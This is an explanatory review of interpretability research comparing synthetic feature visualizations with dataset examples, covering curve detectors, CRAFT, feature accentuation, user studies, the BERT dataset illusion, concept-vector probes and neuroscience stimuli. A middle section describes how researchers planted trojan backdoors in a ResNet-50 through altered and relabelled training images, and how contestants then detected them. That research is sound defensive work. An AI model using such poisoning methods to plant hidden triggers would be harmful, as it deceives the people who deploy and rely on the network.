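| Sampled photographs from the whole range of activations | Matching curves at the top, flat or tilted ones lower down, mostly straight lines near zero | Units that behave quite differently below their peak |
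| Traced the activation for each photograph back to the layer below | Curves in the photographs had caused it | Units that respond to things containing curves, such as clocks |
| Labelled over 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations | Different labels went with different levels of activation | A pattern that people see only because they know the activations |
| Measured all ten units as the orientation changed | As one unit's response fades, another's begins | Ten unrelated units |
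| Drew curves and varied their angle, radius, colour and brightness | Strong responses to plain drawings | Units that need a particular colour, texture or object |
| Drew angles and gradually rounded them | Stronger responses to rounder shapes | Units that respond to any shape with lines in the right direction |

The third test dealt with a trap in the second. Many of the photographs that activated one of the units, number 379, most strongly showed clocks, so a reader could easily have called it a clock detector. Before the nonlinear step, the unit's activation is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations $h_i$ in the layer below:

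$$b + \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

Each term $w_i h_i$ is therefore what one unit below contributed. A unit with an activation of 3 and a weight of 2 adds 6, and one with an activation of 1 and a weight of −4 subtracts 4. For a given photograph, the team took the absolute values of these terms and optimized an image to activate the units below in the same proportions. The resulting image shows whatever in the photograph raised or lowered the activation.

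For the fourth test, Nick Cammarata sorted photographs into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and unrelated images. Unit 379 is active for only 11 per cent of the images, and usually weakly, so counting its activations would mostly measure weak responses. The team instead weighted each activation by its size, so one activation of 500 counted as much as five of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's activity.

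The team attributed the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the unit. When they traced the activations for photographs labelled as unrelated, many of the drawings showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, since he reported that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell faint curves from afterimages. But they settled the disagreement with a method that draws what units in earlier layers respond to, and some of those units are curve detectors too. The labels weren't fully independent either, because Cammarata defined a "curve" as having an orientation similar to the one in the unit's feature visualization.

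The drawn curves are better evidence because the researchers could change one property and keep everything else the same. Some drawings activated a unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset. But in the same test, barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes changed the response dramatically.

Two related articles extend the approach. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how Inception V1 detects curves. The small network's units responded to drawn curves much as Inception V1's did, over a range of angles and sizes. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond when one side of an image has fine detail and the other doesn't. The researchers also tested these units with generated patterns and found that they could respond where no object ended, so they were not simply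 detecting the edges of objects.

This work is good evidence that the curve detectors detect curves, but weaker evidence that feature visualization is useful. Feature visualization was mainly used to form the first guess and to draw the traced contributions. Most of the tests that could have disproved the guess used photographs or drawings. Cammarata and colleagues wrote that there is no substitute for looking at how a unit responds to dataset images.

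The investigation also took months for a handful of units, in a network with thousands, though the team had expected it to take a week. They argue that a quick look is usually enough to identify a unit's main function, because they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. But they had picked a family that looked clear from the start, so their success is weak evidence about the units that people find hard to understand.

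### Masks that show which parts matter

A single image can also combine a feature visualization with something like a heatmap. Fel and colleagues added an optional transparency mask to MACO that fades out the parts of the synthetic image that mattered least.

The mask takes almost no extra computation because MACO already calculates how each pixel affects the unit's activation. The program only has to save these values at each step and average them at the end.

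In the human test of MACO, people who saw masked images did slightly worse than those who saw the same images unmasked, by 0.23 in log-odds, though the difference was not significant. If this difference has the same standard error as the study's other comparisons, the true effect of the mask probably lies between a loss of about 0.5 and almost no gain, so a large benefit is unlikely for these units. But they were all output units for familiar objects such as hot dogs and peacocks, which people may be able to find without a mask. Masks might matter more for a channel with no name, where a reader can't tell which parts of the image are important.

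### Concepts, crops and synthetic images together

A broader combination starts from photographs. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, wanted to explain both what a network sees and where it sees it. The method works on one class at a time:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including the ones it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them and record each crop's activations in a late layer.
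3. Split the table of activations into directions and the amount of each direction in every crop, by the same factorization as in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The team calls the directions concepts, and used 25 of them.
4. Display the crops that contain most of each concept.
5. If the crops for a concept don't seem to belong together, take the top 10 per cent and repeat the procedure in an earlier layer, where the network may not have merged the ideas yet.

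A concept that makes sense to people may be irrelevant to the network's decision. To check, the program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the resulting class score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

which is the share of the variation in $Y$ that remains when every random number except $M_i$ stays fixed. If the score were $3M_1 + M_2$, the first concept would have an importance of 0.9 and the second 0.1. A further step produces a heatmap of where each concept appears in a photograph.

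In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which regions mattered but not why. The two most influential concepts that CRAFT found looked like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

Feature visualization is an optional addition. The optimizer searches for an image whose activations are strong and point mostly in the concept's direction. Fel, Picard and colleagues did this for three classes and judged that the results reflected the concepts shown in the crops. The website Lens, by Fel and colleagues, shows visualizations made this way with MACO for the main concepts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. Visitors see the synthetic images first, ordered by importance, and can click one to see the real crops.

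People did benefit from CRAFT in some settings. In each of three rounds of an online study, participants saw five images with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new images without an explanation. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds, calculated from the published scores.

| Task for the network | No explanation | Best heatmap method | Concepts only | Concepts and heatmaps |
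|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Classifying leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

Adding heatmaps to the concepts raised accuracy by about 10 points for huskies and wolves, but by less than 2 for leaves. Concepts didn't help with the foxes, with or without heatmaps. The paper lists new participants only for the concept-based methods, so the first two columns probably come from the earlier study whose design it followed, and small differences between those columns and the others mean little.

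This is the clearest sign that combining explanations can help people, but it isn't evidence that synthetic images help. Fel and colleagues describe the explanations in these tests as concepts and heatmaps and do not mention feature visualizations. A study could add the synthetic images from Lens as a further condition. Without such a study, we can't rule out that visitors to the site learn everything from the crops.

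### Starting from a real photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin and colleagues) combines the two kinds of image more closely. A normal feature visualization is the same whichever photograph a researcher is puzzled by. With accentuation, the optimizer starts from that photograph and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit.

If $x_0$ is the photograph and $z$ holds the Fourier coefficients of the changing image, the optimizer looks for

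$$z^* = \arg\max_z\; a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))\big) - \lambda\,\big\lVert h(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z))) - h(\tau(x_0))\big\rVert.$$

The first term is the unit's activation after $\tau$, which randomly crops the image and adds noise. The second term penalizes moving away from the photograph, measured by the activations $h$ in an early layer. The program applies the same random crop to both images before comparing them. If $\lambda$ is too small, new objects appear all over the picture, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes.

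Measuring the penalty in pixels works less well. Pixel by pixel, an image with dark and light grey stripes lies between a plain dark grey image and a plain light grey one, but to a person, and to the early layers of a network, the striped image is the most different of the three. With a pixel penalty, the optimizer can therefore add faint patterns to the whole background with little increase in the penalty.

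Accentuation can also show people features that the network did not detect in the original image. Hamblin and colleagues took a photograph of an iguana and accentuated the classes that it activated least, including "school bus", and the optimizer added bus-like features. A photograph that already shows a feature perfectly, on the other hand, would not change. They therefore fade the result according to a heatmap of where the unit responds. They scale this heatmap against many other photographs, because scaling each one separately would highlight a spot even in an image without the feature.

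#### The human test of accentuation

The team tested the method on 50 random units from a middle layer of Inception V1, with about 98 people in each of three groups. One group saw an accentuated image, one saw the photograph that activates the unit most, and one saw no explanation. Everyone chose which of two new image crops activates the unit more.

The test used unusual cases. For each unit, the team took the 1,000 strongest of about 2.45 million activations and picked the crop whose representation in the network was least similar to that of the top photograph. This was the crop to explain and the starting point for the accentuation. Both answer options were similar to it, but one did not activate the unit at all.

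| Explanation | Average accuracy | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 17 |
| Top photograph | 55.9% | 14 |
| Accentuated photograph | 58.4% | 22 |

Accentuations did significantly better than top photographs (p = 0.021), though the gap was only 2.5 points. A gap this small can be real even though the published standard errors are about 5 points, because that is the error one would expect from 98 people answering a single question, and an average over 50 questions is far more precise. The advantage is less certain to hold for other units, because accentuations gave the best result for only 22 of the 50 tested.

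This result is unusual because people did better with optimized images than with a dataset example. But the conditions favoured accentuation. The team deliberately chose cases where the top photograph was a poor guide, and showed one photograph where earlier studies had shown nine. An accentuation also starts from the image being explained, so if the photograph group didn't see that image, part of the gain could come from the image itself and not from the optimization. A fairer comparison would use a few real photographs that resemble the image being explained and also activate the unit.

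### Do people gain from seeing both?

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the combination directly in their covered-square experiment. People who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than people who saw only photographs or only synthetic images.

Photographs and synthetic images probably helped people on many of the same trials. Suppose again that people either recognize the answer or guess. Then they recognized it in 20 per cent of trials without references and in 34 per cent with either kind of image alone, so each kind helped in about 17.5 per cent of the trials where people would otherwise have guessed. By this rough calculation, if the two kinds had helped independently, people shown both would have guessed in $0.80 \times 0.825 \times 0.825 \approx 54$ per cent of trials and scored about 73 per cent. They scored 67 ± 3 per cent.

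The calculation assumes that four or five images of one kind are as useful as nine. The team kept the total at nine, so synthetic images replaced some of the photographs. A researcher who opens a unit's page sees the full set of both photographs and synthetic images. A better test would compare nine photographs alone with nine photographs plus nine synthetic images, preferably on a task where good explanations raise scores by more than 7 points.

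Recent user studies don't separate the contribution of feature visualizations from that of other evidence either. Colin and colleagues showed every participant a synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps together. Görgün and colleagues showed people real image patches next to synthetic ones, but asked how well the two matched, not what they had learned from either.

None of these experiments tests whether feature visualizations help a researcher who takes time to form a guess and then tries to refute it. Participants had a few seconds per trial and couldn't test a guess by asking for another photograph or drawing a curve. Feature visualizations could suggest useful guesses even if they add nothing when people see only a fixed set of images. An experiment could give researchers the same tools with and without feature visualizations, and compare how often and how quickly they reach a description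 that survives testing.

### Can the two kinds of image correct each other?

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that when a concept is hard to name, a set of crops may encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. They suggest that feature visualization might help. The MACO team makes the stronger claim that Lens reduces confirmation bias by showing each concept in two ways. Neither team tested the effect on confirmation bias.

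In some cases, one kind of image did correct the impression given by the other. In *Feature Visualization*, a unit first looked like a dog-head detector, but varied optimized images and photographs of fur overturned that impression. *Curve Detectors* describes a unit in a later layer that looked like a detector for upward curves but also responded, confusingly, at two other angles. The photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the unit made more sense as a detector of tilted circles.

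But the second kind of image can also reinforce a mistake. A person who has just seen nine photographs of dogs will probably find a dog in an ambiguous synthetic image, and may take this as confirmation. Accentuation carries a similar risk. Hamblin and colleagues use it to explain errors, such as a network classifying a barber shop as a truck, apparently because a wrinkled curtain resembled a truck's side. This explanation is plausible, but an optimizer that can add a school bus to an image of an iguana can make many other explanations look plausible too.

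A second piece of evidence adds less if it goes wrong for the same reasons as the first. Suppose two kinds of image would each support a false guess 30 per cent of the time. Both would support it only 9 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but 30 per cent of the time if they always failed together. When they always fail together, the second image makes the reader more confident for no good reason.

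Photographs mislead mainly because some things, such as eyes and faces, occur together in the dataset. Plain optimized images could be a fairly independent check, because they mislead mainly by being extreme and hard to read. More realistic methods are less independent. A generator trained on photographs, or a method such as VITAL that copies the activations of selected patches, can reproduce the photographs' accidental pairings. The resulting images match the photographs more often, but the match is weaker evidence.

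Scrambling a network's weights tests whether explanations that start from real images depend on the network at all. When Hamblin and colleagues scrambled more and more layers, the accentuations drifted towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing the photograph. CRAFT's concepts for a network with random weights mostly grouped crops by colour. Both methods pass the test, so their explanations don't come entirely from the photographs, but this doesn't show that people read them correctly.

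An experiment on confirmation bias could show people one kind of image, ask them to write down what they think a unit responds to, then show them the other kind and let them revise their answer. Half the participants would see the photographs first, and half would see the synthetic images first. The curve detectors would be good test cases because researchers already know a lot about what activates them, and because the clock photographs could mislead participants.

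## What do dataset examples miss that synthetic images can show?

Dataset examples can mislead people by including things that merely accompany the cause of a response, as the clock photographs for the curve detector showed. They also show only the inputs that a unit responds to most strongly, and only those the dataset contains. Optimization can in principle show something that no photograph in the dataset does.

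Most of the experiments with people couldn't detect this dependence on the dataset, because the reference and query photographs both came from ImageNet. A participant who had learned a pattern that holds only in ImageNet would still have chosen correctly.

### One neuron, three meanings

Work on text shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model whose final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron's activation. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages prepared for a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

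Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each set seems to show clearly what the neuron responds to, but the three patterns are unrelated.

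To see how common this was, members of the team looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 14% | 48% | 38% |

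A neuron's top examples showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random mixtures of neurons showed patterns as often as single neurons did, so in this model a clear theme among top examples is not evidence that a researcher has picked a meaningful unit. Image networks may differ, since *Network Dissection* found that random rotations made units harder to interpret.

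Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. First, each collection covers a narrow slice of language, so the top examples from different collections come from different regions of the model's activations. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which collection a sentence came from. Second, the model gives similar sentences similar activations. If one sentence about songs scores highly, similar sentences often do too, and the top ten look alike even if the neuron doesn't encode what they share. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions.

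Some patterns held in all four collections. The team sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is still far more than expected by chance. The team therefore recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets.

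They did not test images, though they suggested that others should. At least one of the causes probably applies to images, because image networks also produce similar activations for similar pictures. Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem, as the "Despair" direction in a vision network showed.

### Flaws that the clean data don't show

Sometimes researchers have no suitable dataset example. A hospital might share a network but not the patient scans used to train it. Researchers could search other scans, but the results with BERT suggest that the top examples from those scans may give a different impression. Or someone may have tampered with a network so that it fails only when a particular thing appears in the image, and the available photographs don't include that thing.

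Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50. Each trojan makes the network give a chosen wrong answer when its trigger appears. Because the researchers know the triggers, they can tell whether an explanation is correct, which is rarely possible for an ordinary channel.

They planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes through ImageNet with a few altered images mixed in.

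| Kind of trojan | Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph redrawn in a texture | Jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

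For the natural-feature trojans, the team relabelled photographs that already contained a feature such as a fork, without changing any pixels. They relabelled about 1 in 1,500 training images, and the network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

They then compared nine ways of constructing images that reveal a trigger. Four were feature visualizations, which maximized either the output unit of the wrong class or ten neurons in the layer before it, using either the Fourier method of 2017 or a small network that generates the image. Most of the other methods optimized a patch that causes the wrong answer when pasted into a photograph. One of the team's own methods, SNAFUE, starts from such synthetic patches and searches for patches of real photographs that produce similar activations.

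For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. People picked the right trigger no more than half the time with any method, and no method worked for the style trojans. Visualizing the output unit with the small drawing network was among the best methods, along with SNAFUE and two kinds of patch made with an image generator. The Fourier visualizations were among the worst, and there was no compelling evidence that they helped. So the kind of feature visualization that did worse than photographs in most experiments also did badly on a task where synthetic images should have an advantage.

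A further 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. They scored highest, but not by a significant margin.

#### Would photographs have worked?

Casper and colleagues didn't test a group that saw dataset examples. They argued that a method based on a dataset can't find a trojan unless the dataset contains the trigger. This is convincing for the patches and styles, because a collection of clean photographs won't contain a smiley pasted into a street scene.

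The case for synthetic images is less convincing for the natural-feature trojans, since their triggers appear in ordinary ImageNet photographs. A researcher could easily run such photographs through the network and look at the ones it wrongly labels as cicadas. Many would probably show forks, the trigger. The usual nine top examples might not, because real cicadas could activate the "cicada" output more strongly.

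The team tested 16 attribution methods, which need an input image. They gave each method images that already contained the trigger patch and measured how well its heatmap matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector.

#### What the competition added

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that opened the test to others. Entrants tried to beat the best earlier score, 49 per cent, and to guess the triggers of four further trojans that the organizers had kept secret. Yun's team set a new record by retraining an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Another entry, *TextCAVs* (2024), produced words instead of images and came third overall.

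| Entry | What it produces | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Real patches that resemble synthetic ones | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Feature visualizations with a diversity term | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimized patches that a diffusion model redraws | 3 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun's team) | Patches from a retrained generator | 4 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | A ranked list of words | 4 of 4 |

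One of SNAFUE's wrong guesses resembles the mistakes that people make with dataset examples. A secret trojan made the network classify images with a potted plant as "punching bag", and the guess was "boxing gloves". Boxing gloves are associated with punching bags, but they had nothing to do with the trojan.

Plain activation maximization has a similar weakness. Prototype Generation (Tagade and Rumbelow) found that maximizing the output for a class tended to bring out its ordinary features and hide the trojan. The paper changed the objective, but its images still showed this tendency. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 both penalized patches that resemble the target class. An optimizer can produce images outside the dataset, but it still shows whatever activates the unit most, which may not be a planted flaw.

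TextCAVs learns a simple conversion from CLIP's representation of a word to the activations of the network under study, then measures how much a small step in the resulting direction raises the output for a class. This let the researcher test any word that came to mind. The automatic version ranks words by how much more sensitive the network is to them than a network without trojans is. RFLA-Gen2 also used a trojan-free network for comparison, which someone checking an unfamiliar network for flaws may not have.

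Across the two studies, several methods led people to the patch and natural-feature triggers, but none led them to the style triggers. Real flaws may be harder to find, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer.

### Backgrounds in concept vectors

Networks and the tools researchers use to study them also pick up flaws by accident. Researchers often look for the direction in a layer that represents "car" by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the layer's activations for photographs with cars from those without. The probe's weights form a concept vector, which researchers usually take to represent cars if the probe is accurate.

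Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed why accuracy is weak evidence. They worked with a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object. For each one, they did the following:

1. Train a probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on more photographs without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly accepts.
3. Train a second probe to tell these mistakes from other photographs without the object.

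The second probe is never shown a car, so it can only learn things that tend to appear with cars. It was still right 74 per cent of the time on average when tested on the real concepts, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. Accidental cues therefore gave it about three quarters of the ordinary probe's margin over chance. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

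The team then used the 2017 method to make synthetic images for the vectors. The images for the ordinary "car" vector seemed to show plants and stretches of road. If $v$ is this vector and $w$ is the vector of the second probe, both scaled to length 1, then

$$v' = v - (w \cdot v)\,w$$

removes from $v$ whatever it shares with $w$. In the synthetic image for $v'$, the roads and plants were far less prominent. Another type of probe, which the team trained with outlines of the objects, also gave images with less background, such as boats with less water and horses with less grass.

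The top photographs in this study showed the same thing as the synthetic images, so the result is less of a success for synthetic images than it seems. Someone who has just trained a "car" probe expects to see cars, but the ordinary probe's top photographs were broad street scenes with buildings and plants. The outline-trained probe's showed shiny metal parts. The difference was visible once the researchers put the two sets side by side.

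The vectors for "building" also often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Neither the synthetic images nor the photographs easily revealed this, and the team noticed it in heatmaps. The team judged all the images by eye and didn't test what other people would conclude from them. So the study is good evidence that concept vectors depend on backgrounds, but it doesn't show that synthetic images reveal this when photographs don't.

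### Images that excite real neurons

Optimizing images is useful to neuroscientists because they can show an animal only a few thousand pictures in a session, and the best picture for a neuron may not be among them. In 2019, three groups optimized images for particular neurons and then tested the images on those neurons.

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, recorded from the mouse primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. They showed each of five mice 5,000 photographs and trained a small convolutional network overnight to predict the responses of more than 2,000 neurons. They applied activation maximization to the network's copies of 150 neurons. Over the following days, they showed the mice the resulting images and recorded the real neurons' responses.

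In one mouse, the researchers compared the optimized images with the best patches from 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same position and size and with the same contrast. Of the 150 neurons, 114 responded more strongly to the optimized image. This difference was significant for 52 neurons, while 11 responded significantly more to the photograph. The optimized image also excited 131 neurons more than small patches of blurred stripes did, which are the traditional stimulus for this region. Many of the optimized images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, which are more complex than the bar of light that Hubel and Wiesel's cell responded to.

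Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, studied the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a much later region where many neurons respond to objects and faces. They had no copy of each neuron to optimize, so they used trial and error with the image generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used for artificial units. Each experiment began with 40 random textures, and the monkey saw each one for a tenth of a second. The program kept the ten images that produced the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating the codes that the generator turns into images. It repeated this for up to 250 rounds.

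In 25 of the 46 experiments, the neuron's strongest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from its strongest response to a photograph, and in 24 of those the response to the synthetic image was stronger. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, reported that their images pushed the activity of neurons in V4, a region between the other two, above naturally occurring levels.

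The strongest response found to a natural image depends on how many natural images the researchers tried. Ponce and colleagues used at most 2,550 in these comparisons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a public set of V4 recordings with 640 natural-style images, all greyscale composites of 64 objects on random backgrounds. With a million photographs, the gap between natural and synthetic images might be smaller, but it probably wouldn't disappear. Ponce and colleagues also tried their method on units of an artificial network, where they could search more than 1.4 million photographs, and most of the synthetic images still produced stronger responses than any of the photographs.

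### Driving a neuron and explaining it

An image that makes a neuron respond strongly is a success if the aim is to control the neuron. A member of Bashivan's team said in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". But a strong response is not enough for a person trying to understand the neuron.

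Ponce and colleagues describe their synthetic images as not life-like and sometimes not identifiable as objects. For one neuron, five of the ten photographs that excited it most showed a monkey's head and torso. Its synthetic images had a brown object on a plain background, with a smaller, rounder pink or brown region on top that contained several dark spots. The photographs suggest a name for what the neuron prefers. The synthetic images leave out the particular monkeys and their surroundings and show which colours and shapes are enough to excite the neuron, but few people would think of a monkey from these images alone.

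The synthetic images could also help predict which photographs a neuron would respond to. Ponce and colleagues used an artificial network's activations to select photographs that were close to a neuron's synthetic image, moderately far from it, or very far from it. The neurons responded most to the close ones. This is similar to the forced-choice test, except that a program judged the similarity, and nobody has shown that a person looking at the same images could do the same.

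An image's resemblance to a neuron's best image can also be a poor guide to how strongly the neuron will respond. In a follow-up on mice, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers made varied images that kept a neuron highly active. They also changed the neuron's best image in random directions to make control images that were closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. The controls produced only about 55 per cent of the response to the varied images, and patches of real photographs that were equally close also produced much weaker responses. People don't compare pictures pixel by pixel, so they might predict responses better, but a single best image doesn't show which changes the neuron tolerates.

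Ponce and colleagues made their images with a generator, and Bladon and Bent warn that when such an image looks like a face, the face may come from the generator and not from the brain region. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments that could help separate these two sources. In the experiments, a monkey's neuron guides two optimizations in the same session, each with a different generator.

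Photographs and synthetic images sometimes show the same features. Walker and colleagues found that the best natural patches closely resembled the optimized images, even though they searched only 5,000 photographs. They cropped each photograph to the small part of the scene that the neuron responds to, which removes much of the irrelevant content that makes dataset examples misleading. Researchers now also combine the two methods. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* optimized images and screened more than a million photographs to find both the most and the least activating stimuli for neurons in monkeys.

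### Which image for which task

The best evidence for dataset examples comes from tests in which people predict which ordinary photographs will activate a unit, but those tests cover only photographs from the same collection as the examples. Taking the examples from one collection and the test photographs from another would show whether the illusion found in BERT also lowers people's scores with images.

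Synthetic images are clearly better for exciting a neuron or unit as strongly as possible. The 2019 studies found this in mice and monkeys and in three brain regions, but they didn't measure whether the images help people understand the neurons.

The case for synthetic images is also good, though less well tested, when the dataset lacks what matters. People did find planted triggers with them, but most of the methods that worked were not the feature visualizations researchers normally use to explain units, and a list of words worked as well as the best images. Photographs might be enough when the trigger is an ordinary object. Neither kind of image has been shown to be better for noticing that a network or a probe relies on backgrounds.
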